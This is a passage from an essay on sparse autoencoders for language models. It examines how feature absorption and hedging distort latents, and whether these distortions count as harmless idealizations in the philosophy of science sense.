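The causal evidence is narrow. Chanin and colleagues describe the projection test for one word in one SAE. They don't repeat the test for every absorbing latent when calculating their absorption rate, which covers only first letters.

Causal evidence may not single out one direction either. When Zhang and colleagues intervened on Pythia, parent and child directions had similar effects. They conclude that the causal effect belongs to the subspace the family shares, not to a unique parent latent. Their own model, in which each child's direction contains the parent's, predicts something like this.

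Neither reply works as well for hedging. A hedged "dog" latent may fire on every dog and nothing else, so its label can match its firing perfectly. Whether its direction is wrong depends on what the network uses, and there is no hedging experiment comparable to the one on "short". One could test this by removing the suspected "labrador" part from the "dog" latent and checking whether the reconstruction then better preserves the model's predictions about poodles.

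### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* whether SAEs find a privileged set of features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, and they developed one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

SAE stitching tests for completeness by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller SAE was missing that information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented the information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice. Leask and colleagues ran this test on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and on two from Gemma Scope.

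Larger SAEs contained both kinds of latent. For example, the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure", while the closest latent in the 768-latent SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's squared error exceeded the larger one's by 0.77 on inputs where the "make sure" latent fired, and by 0.48 on other inputs. So small SAEs miss some of what larger ones capture, as well as being coarser.

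Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, with an average of four active per direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The latent for "Einstein", for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

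A language model was then given descriptions of one latent's meta-latents and had to pick that latent's description out of five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar width, which suggests that large SAEs partly recombine what small ones represent separately.

The breakdowns of "Einstein" and "Rugby" both include a first letter, with "words starting with R" appearing in the one for "Rugby". The decoder directions of absorbing latents should contain such first-letter components. Part of the evidence against atomic latents may therefore be evidence of absorption, observed in the child latents.

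The meta-latents aren't clearly atoms either. They leave 45% of the variance unexplained, and the meta-SAE was also trained to be sparse, which rewards combining features. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist, and advise choosing an SAE's width to suit the task.

### Agreement between seeds

If SAEs found a unique set of features, two SAEs that differ only in their random seed should learn the same dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the latents of such SAEs one to one. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were both matched to the same latent in the other SAE, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

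By this rule, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a Pythia SAE appeared in none of the others. Many of these had accurate explanations, so they weren't all noise.

Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. Absorption falls as the number of active latents rises, which should have raised agreement, but agreement fell. SAEs with an L1 penalty also agreed more than TopK SAEs, although they had the most absorption in SAEBench. A dictionary can therefore be reproducible and still distorted, because if absorption lowers the loss, training favors it whatever the seed.

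Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none. Unstable latents fired less often, so the researchers compared removing some stable latents with removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

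The unstable latents as a group spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so the SAEs had apparently divided the same region of activation space differently. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable latents, compared with 11.3% of stable ones. An SAE's choice of latents therefore seems to be most arbitrary for surface forms, which matters for the absorption tests because they all concern spelling.

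Some of the disagreement between seeds comes from a few very large activation values that, in the middle layers of many language models, put most of the variance along a single direction. Delisle and Tan (2026) point out in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK doesn't penalize large latent activations, so an SAE can build this direction from many different sets of latents whose other components cancel.

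They ranked latents by how much removing each one harmed the model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents. After they removed the dominant direction from the SAEs' input, the share of the top 50 with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in affected models, but agreement across the whole dictionary stayed between 44% and 68%.

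Adding an L1 penalty to TopK also helped, raising agreement among the top 50 on GPT-2 from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. So the L1 penalty, which encourages absorption, can also make a dictionary more reproducible.

Disagreement between seeds shows that the data and the training objective don't lead to one dictionary in practice. It is weaker evidence about whether the network has true features, because most SAE designs failed to find the true features built into the synthetic tests in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

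### What identifiability theorems guarantee

The mathematics of sparse coding includes theorems about when a sparse description is unique. A classical one, by David Donoho and Michael Elad, takes a known dictionary of unit-length directions. The dictionary's coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. If an activation has an exact description with fewer than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

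active directions, then no other exact description is as sparse, and minimizing the L1 penalty will find it.

This guarantee usually doesn't cover SAEs for language models, because they have too many latents relative to their dimensions. The SAE in the "short" example had 16,384 latents in 2,304 dimensions, so its coherence must be at least 0.019. The theorem could therefore cover at most 26 active latents, while this SAE had an L0 of 59. The guarantee is for the worst case, so sparse codes beyond the limit may still be unique.

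A bigger limitation is that the theorem takes the dictionary as given. In the toy model, it guarantees a unique code for "short" under both the faithful dictionary and the absorbed one. The faithful dictionary has a coherence of 0, and its code uses two latents. The absorbed dictionary has a coherence of 0.71, which limits the guarantee to one active latent, and its code uses one.

Other theorems cover learning the dictionary itself. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) calls a sparse coding unique if every alternative that is at least as sparse differs only in the order and scale of its directions. It finds that this typically holds given enough random samples. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the guarantee to noisy data and gives a sufficient number of samples for $m$ directions with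 $k$ active at a time:

$$N = m(k-1)\binom{m}{k} + m.$$

For 50 features with 11 active, this is about 19 trillion samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recovered the same number of features, with 11 active on average, from 15 million samples, which shows that far fewer can be enough.

With a strict hierarchy, however, no number of samples is enough. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the strengths of the parent and child. For any $\delta$,

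$$c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 = (c_1 - \delta c_2)\, f_1 + c_2\,(f_2 + \delta f_1).$$

Whenever the child is present, the parent is too, so the right-hand side never has more active directions than the left. Many dictionaries therefore fit the data equally well. They form the same family as in the earlier proof, where a sparsity penalty selects the absorbed one.

Correlated features that sometimes appear separately don't have this problem, because inputs with only one of them distinguish their directions. This fits the control experiment in *Feature Hedging*, where Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs with enough latents recovered merely correlated features. But the theorems assume that the dictionary has a direction for every feature and can use as many as each input needs. Hedging arises when one of these assumptions fails. The SAE then can't reconstruct the data exactly, and the dictionary with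 the lowest error may contain none of the true directions.

Results specific to SAEs have similar gaps. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a wide enough SAE learns the true features at its optimum when they are extremely sparse, because nearly every activation then contains a single feature. But in a strict hierarchy a child feature always appears with its parent, so the proof doesn't cover the inputs on which absorption happens.

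*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives conditions for identifying the smallest set of features that explains the data, without assuming that the number of features is known. Preferring the smallest set would not rule out absorption in the toy model, because the faithful and absorbed dictionaries both have two directions. But it would help with a related problem, in which an SAE adds latents for combinations of features.

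### The "red triangle" latent

Till argued that sparsity favors latents for common combinations of features, even when the features are independent. His example is a latent for "the" in mathematical prose, which may combine a feature for the word with one for the context. *Feature Hedging* illustrates the argument with an SAE that learns a "red triangle" latent in addition to "red" and "triangle".

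Leask and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction. A small SAE might learn these six features and represent each coloured shape with two active latents. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and represent each coloured shape with one.

Combinations can also displace rare features. Suppose an L1 SAE has three latents, and the third can represent either "red triangle" or a rare, unrelated feature. With unit-length decoder directions, the combination latent reduces the penalty on each red triangle from $2\lambda$ to $1.41\lambda$. Leaving out the rare feature raises the loss by about $1 - \lambda$ each time the feature appears. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and red triangles make up 20% of inputs, the combination lowers the loss more if the rare feature appears on less than 1.3% of inputs.

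*Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar example to argue that sparsity is an imperfect proxy for meaning, so SAEs don't split the space of meanings along its natural divisions. This puts the complaint in realist terms. Realists hold that a network has certain features whether or not anyone finds them useful. Instrumentalists treat features as tools for predicting and controlling the network, much as Paulo and Belrose call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition".

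Realists and instrumentalists needn't disagree about absorption. Suppose the dictionary has all three latents, but the "red" latent doesn't activate on red triangles. A realist would say that the latent misses some occurrences of a real feature, and an instrumentalist would say that anyone who uses it to detect red will miss red triangles. Both would run the same recall test and count the missed red triangles as a failure.

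A realist and an instrumentalist can disagree about the dictionary with nine accurately labelled combinations. A realist who believes the network has six features would say the SAE found none of them. An instrumentalist could accept the dictionary, because "red" is the union of three latents, just as "starts with L" is the union of a capital and a lower-case latent.

But even an instrumentalist has a reason to prefer the six separate features. Suppose green triangles never appeared in training, so the larger SAE learned only eight combinations. The six-latent dictionary can still reconstruct a green triangle exactly, from "green" and "triangle". The eight-latent dictionary's closest reconstruction uses four latents, such as "green square" and "red triangle", each at a third of its usual strength, and leaves a third of the activation's squared length unexplained.

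A realist might accept the "red triangle" latent if the network treats red triangles specially, perhaps because they are often warning signs. The combination would then be a feature in its own right and a child of both "red" and "triangle". Researchers could test this as Chanin and colleagues tested "short", by removing the "red" and "triangle" directions from the latent and checking whether ablating the remainder still changes the model's behaviour. If it does, the latent represents more than "red" and "triangle" together.

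## Whether the distortions are harmless idealizations

A false description can still be useful. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact, yet it predicts the behaviour of real gases well at low pressure. So even if a language model has true features, an SAE that gets some of them wrong might be useful in the same way. That depends on what makes a false assumption harmless.

### Idealization, abstraction and approximation

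In 1985, the philosopher Ernan McMullin described idealization as "deliberate simplifying" that aims for at least a partial understanding of something complicated (quoted in Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). He distinguished between simplifying the model and simplifying the situation itself, as Galileo did in his experiments. SAE research does both. It simplifies the model by assuming that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and its toy experiments simplify the situation by replacing a language model's activations with a few features that the experimenters control.

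In *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), Michael Weisberg likewise defines idealization as intentionally introducing distortion into a theory. Abstraction leaves out details without distorting the rest. London's Tube map leaves out most of the city, which is abstraction. It also draws winding tunnels as straight lines, which *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) gives as an example of idealization.

Norton (2011), in *Approximation and Idealization*, draws a different line. He uses the example of an object of unit mass that falls from rest through a medium with slight resistance. Its speed after time $t$ is

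$$v(t) = gt - \tfrac{1}{2}gkt^2 + \dots,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $k$ measures the resistance. Keeping only $gt$ gives an inexact description of the object's speed, which Norton calls an approximation. If we instead imagine a second object falling in a vacuum, $gt$ describes its speed exactly. This imaginary object is an idealization, meaning a separate system, real or fictitious, with some properties that inexactly describe the original.

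Idealizations in Norton's sense need not be deliberate, and how good they are depends on which property is being studied. He notes that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block when studying how the block stacks, but not how it floats.

By these definitions, an SAE's reconstruction is an approximation of the activation. Its dictionary, read with its labels, is an idealization because it describes an imaginary network in which each latent fires exactly when one concept is present. An absorbed dictionary is like the clay brick. It can describe the activation perfectly and still be wrong about when a concept is present.

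### Three tests of harmlessness

An idealization is harmless if correcting it would make little difference to what the model predicts, according to one definition by Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, which Rice (2018) quotes in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*. For example, ignoring the interactions between gas particles makes almost no difference at low pressure, but at high pressure the interactions matter and physicists need a different law. Whether an assumption is harmless can therefore depend on the question.

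An assumption that affects the answer may still be harmless if the size of the error is known. For the falling object, ignoring resistance overstates the speed by a fraction of about $kt/2$. With $k = 0.01$ per second, this is 1% after two seconds. Norton sets no general limit on acceptable error, because an error of 10% may be small in one context and serious in another.

The remaining test is whether the error can be corrected. McMullin expected scientists to add back what they had left out, which, Rice explains, was supposed to show that the simplification had done no damage. Luo and Chua (2026) argue that philosophers' standard account of this process has become too idealized. They accept a wider range of corrections, made within a model, between models or through measurement.

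A correction makes an error harmless only if the people using the model can apply it. Sullivan describes a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let deposits from roads spread only 5 km while those from farms travelled much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution. A later version removed the limit, so the error was correctable, but this didn't help anyone who had relied on the original results.

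### Whether absorption and hedging are idealizations at all

An idealization in McMullin's or Weisberg's sense is deliberate. SAE researchers chose to assume that features are linear, sparse and separable, but the exception that treats "short" as not starting with S is an unintended product of optimization, so absorption isn't an idealization in that sense.

All three assumptions held in the four-feature experiment, where the features were linear and sparse and had separate directions, but the SAE still absorbed the parent. The assumption that failed was that features occur independently, which would justify an L1 penalty that is the same for a latent's activity whatever other latents are active. Features in a hierarchy aren't independent. If we know that a token is "short", we already know that it starts with S.

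Suppose the penalty instead charged nothing for a parent's latent whenever its child's latent was active. With the toy experiment's frequencies and decoder vectors of length one, the faithful dictionary would have an expected penalty of 0.25 and the fully absorbed one 0.27. Absorption would no longer pay. (Using such a penalty would require knowing in advance which latents are parents of which.)

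Absorption is therefore better described as a consequence of an idealization than as an idealization itself. Treating features as independent keeps training simple but produces the silent exceptions. The 1% error in the falling object's speed is also a consequence that nobody chose, but a physicist can calculate it from the missing term. Someone who knows the sparsity penalty can predict that there will be exceptions, but not which words they will be.

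Hedging comes from a different false assumption, that the SAE has enough latents, or enough active ones, for every feature. Researchers who train a narrow SAE know that it will leave features out. Omission alone would make the dictionary an abstraction, since one with "dog" and no "labrador" is incomplete but not wrong. But minimizing squared error also mixes part of "labrador" into the "dog" latent, which distorts it.

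An unintended error can be harmless, so the three tests apply to errors as well as to deliberate simplifications. Intention still matters in practice because people who distort something on purpose usually know where the distortion is. Sullivan attributes the success of the ideal gas law mainly to its audience, who generally know enough physics to see where it is inaccurate.

The deliberate assumptions are not harmless for every question either. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* considers whether interpretability research challenges a holistic view of language models, roughly the view that each word's meaning depends on its relations to other words. The assumption of separable features matters a great deal to that question, because an SAE divides activations into separate latents whether or not the network does.

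### The argument about absorption

The case for calling absorption harmful can be set out in steps:

1. A distortion is harmless for a given question only if it doesn't matter to the answer, its size is known, or the people using the model can correct it.
2. Absorption's exceptions are systematic and leave no reconstruction error to reveal them, so people using the SAE neither know the size of the error nor can correct it.
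3. Questions about when a concept is present depend on those exceptions.
4. Absorption is therefore not harmless for questions about when a concept is present.

Because the exceptions are systematic, a latent's recall on one text is a poor guide to the size of its error on another. Suppose a latent misses 5% of the words that start with S. If it missed them at random, a researcher could estimate the number of S words in any text by dividing the number of firings by 0.95. But suppose the misses are all the word "short", which might make up 40% of the S words in an article about short selling. The latent would miss all of these, and the researcher's estimate would be 63% of the true number.

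False positives are easier to notice than false negatives. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) takes its title from a false positive, which someone may find by looking through the examples on which a coffee latent fires. The same check on the "starts with S" latent won't reveal that it fails to fire on "short", because "short" never appears among its examples.

### The parallel argument about hedging

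The same standard of harmlessness gives a similar argument about hedging:

1. A distortion is harmless for a given question only if it doesn't matter to the answer, its size is known, or the people using the model can correct it.
2. Hedging spreads parts of other features over many latents and lowers the reconstruction loss, so people using the SAE neither know how much of each feature a latent contains nor can remove it.
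3. Questions about what a latent's direction represents, or what adding it to an activation will do, depend on those amounts.
4. Hedging is therefore not harmless for questions about a latent's direction.

Here the reconstruction loss is worse than uninformative, because it is lower for a hedged dictionary than for the correct one.

Mixing that is too small to matter in any one latent can still matter across many, because small amounts of the same feature add up. In the five-feature experiment with a low L0, four latents all took on some of the same feature. Suppose a researcher steers a model using 50 latents, each at strength 1 and each containing 2% of the same common feature. Together they add that feature at full strength, and removing it would mean changing all 50 latents. If each latent instead contained 2% of a different feature, all at right angles to one another, the combined error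 would have a length of only about 0.14.

### Testing an explanation by removing what it leaves out

Older methods for explaining machine learning have faced similar criticism. LIME, for example, explains one decision of a complex model by fitting a simple linear model to its behaviour on similar inputs. Critics object that these explanations must be wrong, because the complex model doesn't work that way. According to Sullivan, the philosopher Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods like LIME are minimalist idealizations. These simplify a system to pick out the factors that make a difference and distort only the rest.

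Sullivan replies that Fleisher shows only that the methods *aim* at this, not that they succeed. An explanation should have to pass an experimental test, and Sullivan suggests three possible rules. They aren't specific to LIME, so we can apply them to the latent that absorbed "starts with S":

| Rule | What it requires | Result on "short" |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The explanation gives the same output as the model on every input | Passes if the reconstruction is exact |
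| Elimination | Removing whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's decision unchanged | Fails |
| Prob | Another rule holds with a probability above some threshold | Depends on the threshold |

Someone who explains the model's spelling by listing the latents with spelling labels and ruling out all others will miss the latent that absorbed the first letter of "short". Yet ablating that latent sharply lowers the correct letter's score. An SAE can therefore reproduce a model's activations exactly and still support a false account of what caused the model's answer.

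Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination for methods like LIME. Interpretability researchers already have such an experiment for SAEs, because ablating latents does almost exactly what the rule requires.

The probabilistic rule is less strict, so if the explanation fails on only 5% of S words, it passes with a threshold of 0.9. Sullivan thinks such a rule may suit someone debugging a model, but not someone who wants the actual reason for a particular decision.

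### Models that explain without being harmless

Some philosophers deny that a good idealization has to be harmless. Rice argues that many successful models distort the causes they are supposed to explain. The lattice gas automaton, for instance, represents a fluid as point particles that move in six directions on a hexagonal grid. No real fluid is like this, but the model reproduces many patterns of fluid flow.

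Rice's other main example concerns eiders, sea ducks that dive for mussels. They often dive most when currents are strong, even though diving is least profitable then. A model explains this as a trade-off between energy, digestion and the tides over a whole foraging cycle. Such models usually assume infinite populations and offspring that perfectly resemble their parents, so they misrepresent natural selection itself. The false parts can't be separated from the true ones, because the mathematics depends on the false parts.

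Others agree that harmlessness is too strict a standard. *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization* (2022) argues that idealizations can help explain things even if they are not harmless or controllable. Potochnik argues in *Idealization and Many Aims* that distorting real causes improves understanding when those causes are unimportant to a researcher's immediate interests.

These arguments challenge the step from "not harmless" to "not useful", but they don't show that absorption is harmless. Very different systems can share the same large-scale behaviour, which Rice calls universality, and his defence of distorted models applies only if the model and the real system share the behaviour in question. For the lattice gas, that behaviour is the flow. For a question about when a concept is present, it would have to be the pattern of firing, which is where an absorbed latent differs from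 the concept. The pattern also depends on the details of training, since the letters with the most absorption vary from one SAE to another.

Rice's account fits the toy models of absorption much better. A toy model with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions is very unlike a language model, but SAEs trained on either one show absorption. The toy model can therefore help explain absorption even though it misrepresents almost everything else about language models.

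Potochnik's view also requires that the distorted causes be unimportant to the person asking. According to a review of her book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she regards idealization as rampant and unchecked in science but still wants standards that separate good idealizations from poor ones. The latents that absorb first-letter information are clearly important to a researcher who asks when a model represents the first letter of a word, but they may not be important to someone who asks only whether the model represents first letters at all.

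Rice discusses another way to defend a false model, although he does not rely on it. Richard Levins proposed in 1966 that if several models with different assumptions lead to similar results, those results probably don't depend on the details of any one model. Researchers could apply this to SAEs by trusting only what several of them agree on. This would filter out latents that depend on the random seed. It would help less with absorption, because the training objective rewards the same error in every standard SAE, so two of them may both miss "short". The comparison would be more informative if the SAEs had different objectives, for example one standard and one Matryoshka SAE.

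### Correcting absorption from the SAE's own weights

People using an SAE may sometimes be able to correct for absorption. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch absorption creates between encoder and decoder directions could help detect it. In the toy model, a short calculation shows that an exact correction is possible.

The parent's decoder direction $d_1$ is still correct under absorption. So instead of checking whether the parent's latent fires, a researcher can measure how much of $d_1$ the whole reconstruction contains. With no decoder bias, this is

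$$\hat{x} \cdot d_1 = \sum_i z_i\,(d_i \cdot d_1),$$

where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. When the parent is present alone, its own latent contributes 1. When the child is also present, the parent's latent contributes $1-\delta$ and the child's contributes $\delta$, where $\delta$ is the degree of absorption. The total is again 1, which is the parent's true strength.

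In a real SAE, this sum also includes interference from unrelated latents whose directions overlap with $d_1$. Suppose 60 unrelated latents are active, each as strong as the parent, with cosines to $d_1$ of about ±0.02, as is typical of random directions in Gemma-2-2B. Their contributions would partly cancel, leaving an error of around 0.16, which is probably tolerable.

Latents that fire more strongly are a bigger problem, because an unrelated latent that fired as strongly as the "short" latent and had the same small overlap with $d_1$ would contribute as much to the sum as an absorbing one. The weights and activations alone don't distinguish the two cases, so Chanin and colleagues needed ablations. They also warn that a latent's encoder and decoder may differ for reasons other than absorption.

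Checking the correction therefore requires further evidence, such as labelled examples. If the corrected detector finds all 300 of 300 randomly chosen occurrences of the concept, a researcher can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of occurrences in similar text. This would satisfy the known-size test for that concept and that kind of text. On Luo and Chua's broader view, comparing a latent with a linear probe could also count as a correction between models.

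An SAE with 16,000 latents is attractive mainly because nobody has to label thousands of concepts first. Anyone who has enough labels for one concept can train a probe for it directly. The argument about absorption is therefore sound for concepts where people rely on the SAE alone, but not for concepts that someone has checked.

Hedging is harder to correct. Chanin and colleagues found that it affects the encoder and decoder in roughly the same way, so comparing the two directions doesn't reveal it. Measuring the activation along the latent's decoder direction doesn't help either, because that direction is wrong. If a "dog" latent has turned 13 degrees towards "labrador", the measured activation is 0.97 for other dogs and 1.20 for labradors, and nothing in the SAE shows that another feature causes the difference. Retraining with more latents would remove only some of the mixing and might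 introduce absorption.

### Questions that do not depend on the exceptions

Both arguments apply only to certain questions, and each distortion is harmless for some purposes:

| Question | Does absorption matter? | Does hedging matter? |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the SAE preserve the activation? | No | No, it lowers the error |
| Does the language model represent this concept at all? | Rarely, if the concept has a latent | Rarely, if the concept has a latent |
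| Is the concept present on this input? | Yes | Not if the mixed-in features are all its children |
| How strongly is the concept present? | Yes | Yes |
| What will adding the latent's direction do? | Little, for a parent's latent | Yes |

Calling either distortion harmful is hard to justify without saying which question the SAE is meant to answer. Absorption might even help to recover hierarchies among features, and Chanin and colleagues suggest letting it occur for that purpose. In the toy model, the mismatch between the encoder and decoder directions shows which feature is the parent, a clue that an SAE with no absorption would lack.

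However, some uses other than detection also depend on recall, though less obviously. For example, a researcher might conclude that a model did *not* use a concept because the concept's latent did not fire. Suppose a concept is present on 10% of tokens, and its latent fires on 95% of these and never by mistake. When the latent does not fire, the chance that the concept is present falls from 10% to about 0.6%, which on average is good evidence of absence. But if "short" is one of the tokens the latent misses, the concept is present every time the latent does not fire on that word, so the average may be badly misleading for a question about a single input.

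Labels also depend on recall. People who steer a model or draw a circuit usually choose latents by their labels, which leave out the exceptions. So even someone who needs only a latent's decoder direction may pick a child's latent without knowing that it also contains the parent.

### What a label should admit

The last stage of Sullivan's framework is the explanation people receive. An idealization that is sound by scientific standards can still fail at this stage if its users don't realize what it distorts. For most people who use an SAE, the explanation is a latent's label.

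Labeling a latent "coffee" assumes that it matches the human concept, although *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* identifies the relation between latents and concepts as an important question for interpretability. A better label for an absorbed latent might be "starts with S, except for some words with their own latents". This is vaguer than "starts with S", but it's true, and people reading it would know not to infer too much when the latent doesn't activate. The label would then be an openly stated simplification instead of a hidden error.

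A label of this kind works less well for hedging. A reader who saw "mostly dog" would know that the direction includes other features, but there may be a hundred of them, each too small to identify.
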